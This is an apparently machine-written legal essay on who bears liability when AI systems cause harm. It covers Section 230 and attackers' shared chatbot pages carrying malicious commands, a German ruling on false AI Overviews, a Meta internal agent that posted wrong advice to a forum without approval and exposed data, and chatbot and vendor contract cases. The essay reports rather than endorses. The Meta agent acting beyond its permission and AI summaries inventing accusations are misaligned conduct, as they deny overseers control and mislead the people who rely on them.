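If the attacker wrote every word of a shared page and the AI company only stored it, a claim that the company should have screened the page or removed it sooner would almost certainly fail, even if someone had warned the company. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a service keeps its protection from liability after being told about a harmful post. European law is stricter with hosts that know of illegal content.

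A victim might try to avoid the defence by suing over something other than the content, but *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Northern District of California, 2026) shows how limited this option is. Financial advisers whose names and photographs had been used by scammers in fake investment ads sued Meta for failing to act against scams it knew about. The judge held that a service has a duty to warn only if it knows of a conspiracy operating independently of its role as a publisher. He also rejected their contract claim, because Meta had said in its terms of service only that it "aims" to protect users and had promised nothing specific. A similar contract claim against an AI company with equally vague terms would also fail.

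Claims about a product's design have done better. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* reports that the highest court in Massachusetts let the state's suit over Instagram's allegedly compulsive design go ahead in April 2026. A victim of the July attack could argue that Anthropic designed public artifacts badly because a stranger's page could pass for an official one. The comparison is weak, though, because a feature that keeps children scrolling can do harm regardless of what the posts contain, whereas Anthropic's publishing feature harmed nobody until a criminal used it to publish a fake download page. The Ninth Circuit has twice held that a service doesn't lose its Section 230 protection by offering neutral features that help users communicate, even when criminals use them. A complaint that Anthropic's own label was misleading or too hard to see would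 have a better chance, because Anthropic wrote the label.

### The advertisement

Search engines have a strong defence when they rank a page written by somebody else, and selling the top position doesn't by itself weaken it. The disagreement over whether the December attackers paid Google therefore makes little difference under current law. It would matter under a draft Senate amendment from Senator Warner's office, which would remove the protection to the extent that a company "accepted payment to make the speech available".

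Who wrote the advertisement matters much more, and Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in northern California decided two cases that depended on it on March 24, 2026. In both, scammers used Facebook and Instagram ads to push up the price of worthless Chinese shares. In the advisers' suit, *Suddeth*, the plaintiffs said that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads, but not that Meta had helped write them, so Section 230 barred most of their claims. The judge allowed them to amend the complaint. The Next Web's *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill a fake-investment-ad lawsuit* (2026) reports that Meta moved to dismiss the new version in May, again relying on Section 230.

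The other case was *Bouck v. Meta*, brought by investors who had bought the shares. They alleged that the scammers had used Meta's advertising tools, one of which generates text and images with AI. The judge's opinion, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026), describes a Reuters journalist's test of that tool. When the journalist asked for an ad about 10% weekly returns, the tool added a promise of "steady weekly income with our proven system". The judge reasoned that language like this was still Meta's creation, even though the scammers had prompted the ads. If the investors could prove that Meta's tool had generated some of the false statements, Section 230 would not protect Meta.

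The judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so he assumed the allegations were true and decided no facts. His ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it didn't get the investors any money. On June 11 he dismissed the case under a 1998 federal law that bars certain state-law class actions over false statements in connection with securities. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, points out that the argument that had defeated Meta's Section 230 defense also caused this dismissal, because the suit became a securities case once Meta counted as an author of the false statements. Another judge in the same court dismissed two similar suits in July for the same reason.

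The owner of the infected Mac bought no shares, so securities law wouldn't be an obstacle, and the reasoning in *Bouck* could help the owner more than it helped the investors. But using it against Google or Microsoft would require evidence that one of their AI tools helped write the ad, and no such tool appears in the published accounts. Even with that evidence, the ad may have contained little that was false. The July ad linked to the real claude.ai, and most of the deception was on the linked page. A search engine's AI that improved the wording of such an ad might not have contributed materially to the fraud.

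### The model's own words

OpenAI is in a weaker position than Google because its model wrote at least part of what the Mac's owner read. *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*, by the law professor Volokh, makes the best-known case that a company is responsible for such text. The paper is about defamation, but its argument also applies to harmful instructions. Section 230 protects those who pass on other people's messages, whereas a chatbot composes new ones. Readers also trust the answer because they trust the chatbot, and immunity could leave the victim with nobody to sue. This last point is less persuasive here because the victim could, at least in theory, sue the criminal.

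The opposing argument is that a language model produces each word from patterns in text that other people wrote, so its output is arguably a rearrangement of their information. Jess Miers defended immunity for ChatGPT in a 2023 article that Volokh cites. Volokh replies that people also learn their words from others. A blogger who copies single words from a hundred websites and assembles them into a libel is still its author. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* offers a more practical test, under which this "remix" argument should fail if the plaintiff can prove that the false information didn't exist anywhere before the chatbot produced it.

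Volokh accepts an exception for output that accurately restates existing material, which could cover several of the cases described earlier. When Google's AI Overview gave Alex Rivlin an impostor's phone number, it may have been repeating a number that a criminal had posted. Google could argue that the criminal provided the information. Rivlin's lawyer would answer that Google's summary presented the number as the cruise line's, and that this false statement was new if no source page had explicitly made it.

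Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) argue in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that immunity is likely to depend on a system's design. A basic language model imitates patterns and generates new text, so its output is hard to describe as someone else's information. A tool that finds a web page and quotes it is closer to a search engine. An awkward consequence is that a company could strengthen its defence by having its chatbot copy a criminal's page word for word.

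The December case is more complicated because the attacker also wrote the prompt. If the attacker dictated the whole guide and told ChatGPT to repeat it, the guide was the attacker's information, and OpenAI did little more than a word processor would. If the attacker supplied only the harmful command and ChatGPT wrote the rest, OpenAI's role would be harder to defend. Huntress found phrases in the conversations such as "safely removes" and "does not touch your personal data", which made the command look harmless. If ChatGPT wrote those assurances with no way to verify the command, it arguably contributed to the deception, as Meta's tool allegedly did in *Bouck*. The attacker's request for reassuring language wouldn't protect OpenAI, since the statute also covers anyone responsible "in part".

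The attacker's prompt would settle much of this, and OpenAI may still have it even if the public page shows only the instructions. A victim who gets past a motion to dismiss could demand it, which is another reason the early stage of the case matters so much.

Section 230 may not protect AI companies from victims' claims. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law as a congressman, doesn't think it covers text generated by a chatbot, Reason reports, and Henderson and colleagues note that Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch has suggested the same. Neither opinion is binding. In 2023 Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to expressly exclude generative AI from the protection, according to Fortune (2025). A company could cite that bill as a sign that existing law might protect generative AI.

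No American court appears to have ruled by early December 2026 on whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's own answers. One reason is that AI companies have avoided the question. OpenAI defeated a radio host's defamation suit, *Walters v. OpenAI*, without raising Section 230. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that OpenAI saw no reason to risk a bad precedent when it could win under ordinary defamation law. Character Technologies didn't raise Section 230 either in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide. A court may have to decide the question in a suit against xAI by three teenagers who allege that Grok turned their photographs into sexual images. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, expects the case to test the law's boundaries.

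The trend favours plaintiffs, at least early in a case. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) says courts have become more reluctant to dismiss suits under Section 230 when plaintiffs allege that AI tools materially contributed to unlawful content. Blavin represented defendants in the Ninth Circuit appeal, so he has little reason to exaggerate this reluctance. A court would most probably refuse to apply Section 230 to instructions that a model largely composed, but would apply it to a page that a user wrote and the company only hosted.

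Even if OpenAI lost the defence, the Mac's owner would still have to show that OpenAI owed a duty to a stranger who read an answer written for somebody else. That is harder than showing a duty to a customer who asked the question. The sharing feature helps the owner's case, because OpenAI built it so that strangers could read the answers. California law on pure economic loss is another obstacle. The judge in *Bouck* let the investors' negligence claim proceed despite that law, but The Volokh Conspiracy doubts that he was right.

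### What immunity does to screening

Section 230 was partly meant to encourage screening. In 1995 a New York court had treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's libel, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. A service that never looked at its users' posts would have been safer. Congress removed that disincentive and also protected companies that remove objectionable material in good faith, but it didn't require them to screen anything. A host therefore has the same defence when a criminal's shared page gets through, whether it checks every page or none.

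The company's remaining incentive to act is mostly concern for its reputation, which carries some weight when criminals use its own name as bait. After Trend Micro reported the shared Claude chats, Anthropic banned the accounts, disabled the conversations and began adding protections to the sharing feature, but people had already visited the pages. Huntress had publicly warned about shared chats seven months before the July attack, and it says that Anthropic still did not vet public artifacts at the time of the attack beyond displaying its standard notice. Huntress's warning would be damaging evidence in an ordinary negligence case, but it is irrelevant if the attacker counts as the sole author of the page.

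The search engine has less to lose, because few victims will blame it for a page on somebody else's site, and it earns money when people click on an ad. Yet it may have had the cheapest precaution. Somebody other than Anthropic was advertising Anthropic's app with a link to a page that anyone could have made. Google or Microsoft could hold such ads until the brand's owner confirms them. Trend Micro recommends stricter verification for ads that lead to shared AI conversations. It also suggests that Anthropic look for shared chats that contain typed commands or download instructions and attract visitors from paid ads.

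The main argument against liability is that hosts would remove too much out of fear. EFF (2023), a digital rights group, warns that without Section 230 many platforms would filter heavily or stop hosting users' content, and that some smaller ones would close. It notes that YouTube's users uploaded 500 hours of video a minute in 2022, far more than people could review. This is a serious objection to making every host liable for every post, but a much weaker one to a narrow check on shared chats, which are mostly text and are stored on the servers of companies whose models can read them. Banning commands would be a mistake, because programmers share harmless ones all the time. A company could instead delay publishing a page with instructions to download and run something from an unfamiliar address, or put a prominent warning beside the command.

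Liability can also discourage screening if courts define knowledge too broadly. In *Bouck*, Meta said it hadn't known what was in the ads because software had reviewed them. The judge answered that Meta had chosen to use software and couldn't plead ignorance because of that choice. Goldman criticises him for dealing so briefly with the difficult question of when a machine "knows" something. If a company were deemed to know everything its software scanned, it would be safer not scanning unless Section 230 protected it. Prodigy faced this problem in 1995. Under a better rule, courts would ask whether the scan was reasonable, and would count a missed page against the company only if a competent check would have caught it.

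Refusing immunity only for text that a model wrote could still improve screening of text that people wrote. A company worried about liability for its model's instructions would have to scan shared pages for dangerous commands, and the same scan would catch commands that a criminal typed. This rule would give Google and Microsoft no new reason to check the ads.

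## The Munich judgment on Google's AI Overviews

American courts have yet to decide whether Section 230 covers an AI's own answers, but a German court has decided a similar question under European law. On May 28, 2026, the Regional Court Munich I held Google directly responsible for false statements in its AI Overviews. The case was about two publishers' reputations and involved no hacking. But Google argued that it had only summarised other people's web pages, a defence that any AI search company might use against a hacked user.

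The claimants were a Munich publishing house with 12 imprints and a subsidiary that publishes on technology and history. The publishing house sells its books and magazines through an online shop called Verlagshaus24. In January 2026, when someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"). The court quotes from the two AI Overviews that this search produced in its judgment (LG München I, 2026). One began with "Yes" and said the publisher was known for dubious business practices. Between them, the overviews claimed that the business lured customers into subscription traps, billed them after phone calls that never took place, and often changed its name. Google's AI had mixed in information about other firms. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning about a different company, didn't mention the publishers.

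The publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on February 2. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints at that email address, so they complained again through its online form. On February 10 the search still produced much the same text, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. Later versions of the overview included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

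The court granted an interim injunction, a provisional order that can be made quickly, before a full trial. It bars Google from repeating the listed claims in Germany or elsewhere in the EU. Each violation can lead to a fine of up to €250,000 or detention for Google's managers. The publishers had not sought damages, and the court awarded none. Google must pay 80% of the court fees and each publisher 10%. Google argued that the text had already disappeared, but the company had not signed a binding promise to keep it from returning, and its algorithms could have produced the same claims again.

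The court rejected two of the publishers' requests. They asked it to ban the claim that they worked with a particular debt collector. The court did not consider this claim damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers hadn't disproved it. They also asked it to ban the statement that they sold subscriptions and collected debts by dubious means. Neither overview contained that statement, and the court would not ban a conclusion that readers might draw for themselves.

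### The older rules for hosts and search engines

Under Article 6 of the EU's 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA), a host, meaning a company that stores information at a user's request, isn't liable for that information while it doesn't know that the content is illegal. If someone claims damages, the host must also have been unaware of facts that made the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it keeps the exemption only if it quickly removes or blocks the material. Section 230, by contrast, protects an American host even after a warning. In the EU, if someone reports a shared chat containing a malicious command and the host leaves it online, the next victim may therefore have a claim against the host.

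Even with the exemption, a court can order a host to stop or prevent a violation. German law allows such orders even if the defendant was not at fault. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* explains that the law distinguishes between direct interferers, who cause the harm themselves, and indirect interferers, who only contribute to it, for example by helping people find a harmful page.

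In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, treated search engines as indirect interferers, which have to act only after someone has specifically notified them of a violation that is obvious at first glance. The judges reasoned that people couldn't make sensible use of the internet without search engines, and that a search engine usually has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it lists, so it can't investigate their claims. In 2013 the same court had held Google responsible in principle for autocomplete suggestions that Google's own software put together, but normally only once Google knew of the violation.

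Google wanted the Munich court to apply these precedents to AI Overviews. On that view it had done nothing wrong, because the publishers' complaint hadn't revealed an obvious violation.

### Why the court treated the text as Google's own

The court first noted that, unlike a list of links, the overviews answered the search with "Yes", arranged the accusations under their own headings and included advice for readers. It attributed the text to Google because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

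The court put even more weight on the fact that some claims appeared in none of the sources. No linked page connected the publishers with the dubious firms or accused them of changing names. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Germany's association of publishers and booksellers gave a sworn statement denying any connection, and that Google did not seriously contest it. The invented claims also weakened Google's argument that it couldn't check. A search engine can't verify the whole web, but Google could have compared its summary with the linked pages without contacting anyone. The court also didn't think that liability would threaten people's use of the internet, since they could still find pages through ordinary links.

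Google was liable for more than invented accusations. Others, such as the claim that nobody could reach the publishers by phone, may have come from customers' reviews. The court held that Google had adopted these as well, because it had written new statements based on them. Since the statements were damaging, Google had to prove that they were true, and anonymous reviews weren't enough.

The court's final reason was that the older rules would have left the publishers without a remedy. The publishers couldn't sue the law firm or the other websites, because none of them had made the accusations. If Google only had to remove obvious violations, it could also have ignored any false claim that took some investigation to disprove.

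The court considered whether Google must check an overview only after receiving notice of a violation, but it did not decide because the publishers had given notice twice. It refused, however, to limit the duty to obvious violations. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, suggests that this duty to investigate complaints may end up mattering more to search companies than the question of whose words the overview contains.

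### Google's argument that users can check

At the hearing, Google's lawyers argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can follow the links to check an answer. The court accepted that this might be true but replied that people are normally responsible for a false statement even if their audience could have disproved it.

Under German press law, a publisher can be liable for a front-page statement that makes complete sense by itself, even if a reader would learn more from the article inside. The court reasoned that an AI Overview is also complete in itself. The overviews in this case gave no sign of being unreliable, so readers had no reason to look further. The court added that an overview would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if people had to check every link.

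The court based its ruling on how the text would appear to a reader, so Google might be able to change the result with a prominent warning. A warning would give readers a reason to check, but a speaker would still be responsible for a statement that others could disprove. The judgment cites no statistics on how often readers click through to the sources, although Moneywise attributes the ruling to the fact that almost nobody does.

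### The Frankfurt and Berlin decisions

Frankfurt's regional court had considered an AI Overview in September 2025, as PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* describes. A group of plastic surgeons objected to an overview about penis enlargement. One sentence wrongly described surgeons as severing the part of the penis inside the body, when they cut only the ligaments that hold it. The group relied on competition law, accusing Google of abusing its dominant position. The court thought that a false overview could well break that law, and it doubted Google's claim to have no influence over what the AI wrote. But the next lines of the overview explained the operation correctly. The court read the overview as a whole, found that it wasn't false, and rejected the application.

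In a security case, context might help a company whose answer included a risky command with a clear explanation of what it would do. It would be little help with a fake download link, because the surrounding text doesn't change where the link leads.

Google won a trademark case in Berlin on June 1, 2026, four days after it lost in Munich. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company complained that Google's AI answered requests for "scent twins" by listing cheap imitations of its branded perfumes, with links to the sellers. To prove infringement, the company had to show that Google used the brand names in its own commercial communication. The court held that a reasonably attentive user would see the overview as just a new format for search results. It also found that Google had no determining influence over the content, which depended on the user's request and on what other people had published.

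That finding is hard to reconcile with the Munich court's view that only Google can influence the algorithms. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* finds the Berlin view shaky because Google picks the model, sets its parameters and decides how the answers appear. Google controls the system that produces the sentences, even though it doesn't choose each one. For a security breach, that control should matter more than the choice of sentences, because it lets Google decide whether to check links before showing them.

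SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), another law firm's commentary, argues that the two rulings may be compatible because the Berlin overviews stayed close to the linked pages, while those in Munich added false accusations. This explains the different results well, but the Berlin court went further. It thought users would recognise a summary of other people's content even if the AI didn't refer to its sources. Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach and warns that treating every summary as the company's own statement could make companies remove too much. The perfume company chose not to argue that Google should have acted after its complaint, so the Berlin court didn't consider that duty, which the Munich court had discussed.

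Neither ruling binds other courts. Google said it would appeal the Munich judgment (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*), but no appeal decision was known by early December 2026. The Federal Court of Justice may address the subject first in another case. Vetrugno reports that a higher court in Hamm imposed a similar responsibility under unfair-competition law in May 2026 and allowed an appeal.

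### Whether the reasoning covers security advice

Suppose a woman in Munich asks Google where to download PDFgear, and the AI Overview sends her to the fake site described earlier. She could cite the Munich judgment to argue that the overview was Google's own content and that the DSA exemption therefore doesn't apply. That argument would help her more than it helped the publishers, because the exemption can block a claim for damages but not an injunction.

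She would still have to prove much more than the publishers did. An injunction wouldn't return her money, so she would need damages, which German courts generally award only if the defendant was at fault. The main negligence provision, section 823(1) of the Civil Code, protects property and certain other rights but doesn't cover pure economic loss. The publishers had a protected right in their business reputation, but someone whose bank account has been emptied may have no equivalent right.

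Section 675(2) of the Code is another obstacle. Someone who merely gives advice or a recommendation isn't liable for the resulting loss unless a contract, a tort or another law makes them liable. German courts sometimes infer a contract to give correct information when the adviser can see that the other person will base an important decision on the answer. Inferring one from a free web search would be a considerable step.

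The hacked user asked the question and acted on the answer, so she can argue more easily than the publishers that Google owed her a duty of care and that the overview caused her loss. The publishers had not relied on the overview, and their harm came from what other people might believe about them.

But her reliance also lets Google reuse the argument that failed in Munich. The publishers couldn't have protected themselves by checking a link, so the Munich court had no reason to ask whether they had been careless. The hacked user could have checked, so even if Google were responsible for the overview, it could ask a court to reduce her damages for comparative fault. She could answer with the Munich court's reasoning, since someone with no reason to doubt an answer is hardly careless for not checking it.

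It also matters where the malicious link came from. If the AI invents a login address and a criminal later registers it, the case resembles the one in Munich, because no source contained the address. If the overview accurately copies a link from a criminal's page, it is harder to argue that Google invented the link. The court's argument about a missing remedy is also weaker here, because the user could in theory sue the criminal, while the Munich publishers could sue only Google.

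Her best reply is that the Munich court also held Google responsible for accusations Google had reworded from reviews. If the overview describes the page in Google's own words as PDFgear's official download page, Google has arguably adopted the criminal's claim. If the overview only quotes the page and names it as the source, the case is closer to the one in Berlin.

A duty that starts only after a complaint would also do little to protect users from being hacked. A publisher can recover some of its reputation once Google corrects the overview, but a correction comes too late for anyone who has already been defrauded or hacked, as in Alex Rivlin's case. For links to downloads and login pages, the duty would have to begin before the first complaint to be useful.

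### What the ruling would make Google do

In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders welcome the judgment. They argue that Google would be liable if it hired people to write its summaries, and that excusing it because it uses AI would reward companies for replacing people with machines, even unreliable ones. They accept that liability could make some AI products unprofitable, but see no reason for the law to protect products that people can't trust.

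They multiply an error rate of about 10% by more than five trillion searches a year to estimate that there are 16,000 wrong summaries per second. This estimate is too high because it assumes every search produces an overview. They acknowledge that most errors are harmless.

Google answered that the "overwhelming majority" of its overviews are accurate and that they are meant to reflect information already on the web. Its statement, reported in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), also repeated that "people can dig deeper and verify". The accuracy claim has some support, since The Decoder cites an analysis by the AI startup Oumi that found 91% of the overviews it tested were correct. But average accuracy is a poor measure of how often Google recommends malicious sites, and reflecting the web does not protect users when a criminal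 wrote the page.

The injunction puts little financial pressure on Google, which risks a fine only if it repeats the banned claims about these two publishers. If other courts follow the ruling, Google will have more reason to compare its summaries with their sources, but this could be difficult. Oumi found that the linked pages did not support 56% of the correct answers, so a strict comparison would flag many true statements as well as false ones. It would also miss a malicious link that the AI had copied correctly. Google would have to check the link itself to catch that, and would have more reason to do so if hacked users could win damages.

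## Wrong technical advice that exposed data at Meta

In March 2026, an AI agent gave bad advice inside Meta and an employee followed it, whereas Google's AI Overviews reached people outside Google.

Someone at Meta posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an internal AI agent to analyse it. Only the engineer was supposed to see the answer, but the agent posted it on the forum without asking for approval. An employee then followed the advice, which was wrong. As a result, staff could open company and user data they had no permission to see. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) says the exposure lasted almost two hours. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, which relies on the first report by the news site The Information, says it lasted more than two. Meta rated the incident SEV1, the second-highest level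 on its scale.

Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled". Clayton said the agent had changed nothing itself and had only posted inaccurate advice, which a human could also have done. Clayton also said the employee knew the advice came from a bot, because the reply had a notice in its footer and the employee had acknowledged on the thread that it was a bot. According to Clayton, the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the advice had known better or made other checks.

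The agent posted the answer by itself, without approval. The engineer who had asked for the analysis might otherwise have spotted the error before anyone else read it. But if that engineer would have posted the answer unread, the missing approval made no difference. The rest of the incident is an ordinary case of a person following a recommendation.

### Whether it matters that a human could have made the same mistake

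Clayton's comparison describes the danger well. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the agent didn't need privileged access to cause a breach, only a human who trusted its output. But the comparison is a weak defence against liability. Employers are liable to outsiders for their employees' carelessness in the course of their work, a rule called *vicarious liability*. If a human engineer had posted the same careless answer and an outsider had been harmed by it, Meta could have been liable too.

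The comparison also leaves out what a careful human would have done before posting. The Verge suggests that a person might have tested the answer further. This matters because a false statement is negligent misrepresentation only if the person who made it was careless. The standard American statement of the rule is section 552 of the Second Restatement of Torts, which *§ 6.6.5 Negligent Misrepresentation* quotes in its account of Arizona law. It applies to anyone who, in the course of their business or employment, supplies false information to guide others in business transactions. They are liable for financial loss if they "fail[ed] to exercise reasonable care or competence in obtaining or communicating" the information and the others justifiably relied on it.

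The adviser doesn't have to be a professional, as Tennessee's supreme court held in an opinion published by Tennessee Courts. But under section 552, only the person or small group that the adviser means to guide, or knows the information will reach, can sue. In *Nycal v. KPMG* (1998), reproduced in the Berkman Klein Center's *B. Economic Harm*, an investor read an auditor's report on a company and bought shares in it before it went bankrupt. The investor lost because the auditor hadn't known about the purchase. An employee who asks a question on a company forum is in a much better position, since the answer is meant for them.

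Justifiable reliance is harder to show. In England, a claim under *Hedley Byrne*, the bank-reference case described earlier, also requires reasonable reliance. In *Steel v NRAM* (2018), a borrower's solicitor wrongly told a bank that her client was repaying its whole loan, and the bank gave up its security without checking its file. The UK Supreme Court held that the solicitor owed the bank no duty, because a careful lender would have checked and she had no reason to expect this one wouldn't.

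A lawyer defending the maker of Meta's agent would compare the engineer to that bank, because the engineer knew that a bot had written the advice and could presumably have tested the change somewhere harmless first. But the solicitor was working for the other side of a deal, whereas a company gives its staff an internal agent so that they will use its answers. "Known better" is also an odd criticism if, as seems likely, the employee who acted was the one who had asked the question, since people ask about what they don't know. The criticism about checks is fairer, but it also applies to Meta, which could have required a second person to approve any change to who can open user data. That would have caught bad advice whether it came from a person or a machine.

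None of this is likely to reach a court. Meta ran the agent, employed everyone involved and held the data, so it bears its own costs. In theory it could sue the engineer. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords let an employer recover from a lorry driver whose carelessness had cost it money, but the decision was so unpopular that British insurers agreed not to use it except in unusual cases. Meta also has a practical reason not to sue, because engineers who expect to pay for their mistakes will be slower to report them, and in an incident like this one a delay leaves data exposed for longer.

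### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Air Canada made a bolder version of the argument that a company isn't responsible for its bot's mistakes in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case. Jake Moffatt visited the airline's website in November 2022, on the day their grandmother died. The chatbot told Moffatt that they could fly first and apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. In the same answer, the words "bereavement fares" linked to a page that said the airline gave no reductions after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied in time, but got no refund. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

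To succeed, Moffatt had to show that:

1. Air Canada owed them a duty of care;
2. the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading;
3. Air Canada had been careless in making it;
4. Moffatt had reasonably relied on it; and
5. this had caused them a loss.

The tribunal found that Air Canada owed the customer a duty because of their ordinary relationship as business and customer. Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

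Air Canada also said that Moffatt could have found the right answer on the linked page. Rivers replied that customers have no reason to know which part of a company's website is accurate, or to check one part against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

This small case is weak authority, but companies should be careful about dismissing it. The law academic Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it "a low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis. No lawyer argued it, since Moffatt appeared in person and an employee represented the airline. Rivers had no evidence of how Air Canada had built or tested the chatbot, so he came close to inferring carelessness from the wrong answer alone. A better-prepared company would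 bring its test records and its contract. Air Canada relied on the terms of its tariff without producing the relevant part, and Rivers held that it had not proved a contractual defence.

The reasoning about checking advice does not fit Meta's engineer well. The grieving passenger had no way to tell which of the airline's two pages was right, whereas the engineer had a warning in the footer, professional training and probably a way to test the change. The reasoning would fit an ordinary customer who asks a company's support chatbot how to secure an account and gets a dangerous setting.

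### If the agent had come from a vendor

Suppose the same events happened at a company that, unlike Meta, had bought the agent from a vendor. The company has spent money investigating the exposure and wants the vendor to pay.

The company would probably have to rely on its contract. Many American states apply an *economic loss rule*, which stops a party to a contract from suing in negligence over a purely financial loss that the contract could have covered. *HR Software Loophole* (2026), a law article about HR software, finds that tort claims rarely overcome the rule. But the rule has gaps. In a Maine suit against an IT provider, published by Justia, the plaintiff pointed out that the state's highest court had never applied it to service contracts.

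AI companies' standard contracts leave most of the risk with the customer. The table summarises versions published between 2023 and 2025. The companies revise these terms often, and large customers negotiate their own.

| Terms | Who must check the output | Most the provider will pay | What the provider's indemnity covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business (2023) | The customer, with human review where appropriate | What the customer paid in the previous 12 months, with exceptions that include gross negligence | Claims that the service infringes somebody's intellectual property |
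| Anthropic, commercial (2025) | The customer, which must also warn its users to check factual statements | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Intellectual property claims |
| OpenAI, consumer (2024) | The user | $100, or what the user paid in the previous 12 months if that is more | Nothing |

Microsoft went further in its 2025 terms for the consumer version of Copilot, describing the product as being for entertainment purposes only.

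An *indemnity* is a promise to cover somebody else's loss or legal claim. The indemnities in the table would help a customer whose AI-written brochure copied a photographer's work, but they don't cover a customer whose engineer followed bad advice. Some indemnities protect the AI company instead. Under OpenAI's 2023 business terms, a customer that built an application on OpenAI's model had to cover OpenAI against outsiders' claims arising from that application.

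A cap on the vendor's liability can matter more than who was at fault. If the company pays its vendor $200,000 a year and the breach costs $3 million, a cap of one year's fees leaves the company with at least $2.8 million of the loss, even if the vendor was entirely to blame. The company may recover less than the cap because these contracts usually exclude lost profits and other indirect losses.

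A vendor that builds its agent on another company's model can owe a customer more than it can recover from the model provider. Suppose a large customer persuades the vendor to accept liability of up to $2 million, while the vendor's contract with the model provider caps the provider's liability at $500,000. If the model was at fault and the customer claims the full amount, the vendor pays $1.5 million that it can't pass on. The vendor therefore has a strong reason to test the agent's advice. The model provider has less reason to do so, although it could improve the advice for every vendor at once.

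The wrong answer may not breach the contract, since the customer agreed to check output. The unapproved post would be a better ground for a claim. If the vendor's documentation said the agent would wait for approval before posting, the customer could argue that the product did not work as promised. The liability cap would normally still apply.

### When a cap fails

A lawsuit about a human help desk is testing how far a provider can rely on such a cap. In 2023, hackers broke into Clorox, the American bleach maker, which had outsourced its IT service desk to Cognizant. According to Clorox's complaint, a hacker called the desk, said they had no password and was given one. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) quotes the agent's reply in one call: "Oh, OK. OK. So let me provide the password to you OK?" Clorox says this happened repeatedly and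 that the desk's staff never checked who was calling, for example by asking for an employee number or a manager's name. SecurityInfoWatch's *Clorox Lawsuit Underscores the Legal Risks in Cybersecurity Outsourcing* reports that Clorox also says it had given Cognizant procedures for handling such requests.

Clorox wants $380 million from Cognizant, about $50 million of it for cleanup and most of the rest for products it couldn't ship. TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach* lists Clorox's four claims: breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith, gross negligence and intentional misrepresentation. Cognizant answers that Clorox hired it for a narrow help-desk service, which it performed reasonably, and not to manage cybersecurity. A Cognizant spokesman blames Clorox's own "inept internal cybersecurity system" in CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant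 For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*. The published call transcripts are partial, and Clorox chose them for its complaint. Maxie Reynolds, a security expert not involved in the case, told Reuters that a fair judgment would need the full transcripts.

The parties' 2013 contract capped damages and excluded indirect losses, but the cap did not cover gross negligence or certain duties about data. *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*, a commentary by the law firm Hunton, reports that a California judge refused to dismiss the $380 million claim at this early stage. Cognizant argued that password resets were low-level administrative work, but the judge treated them as a critical security function, so failing at them could amount to gross negligence. Atkins (2026), in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*, reports that the March ruling, the latest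 reported, removed the claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit proceed. Clorox has asked for a jury trial, but Hunton thinks the threat of uncapped damages could matter most in settlement talks.

Even without an exception in the contract, California courts won't enforce some limits on liability. Section 1668 of the state's Civil Code makes it unlawful to contract out of responsibility for certain kinds of wrongdoing. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), a disabled girl had drowned at a city summer camp after her mother signed a release. The state's supreme court held that the release couldn't excuse gross negligence. The court extended these limits on contracts in April 2025, in a dispute between a barbecue sauce company and its manufacturer. Nair explains in *California Supreme Court Strikes Willful Injury Limitation in BBQ Sauce Manufacturing Dispute*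 that the manufacturer had allegedly copied the sauce and tried to sell it to the company's own customer. The court held that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury, and the National Law Review notes that this applies however sophisticated the parties are.

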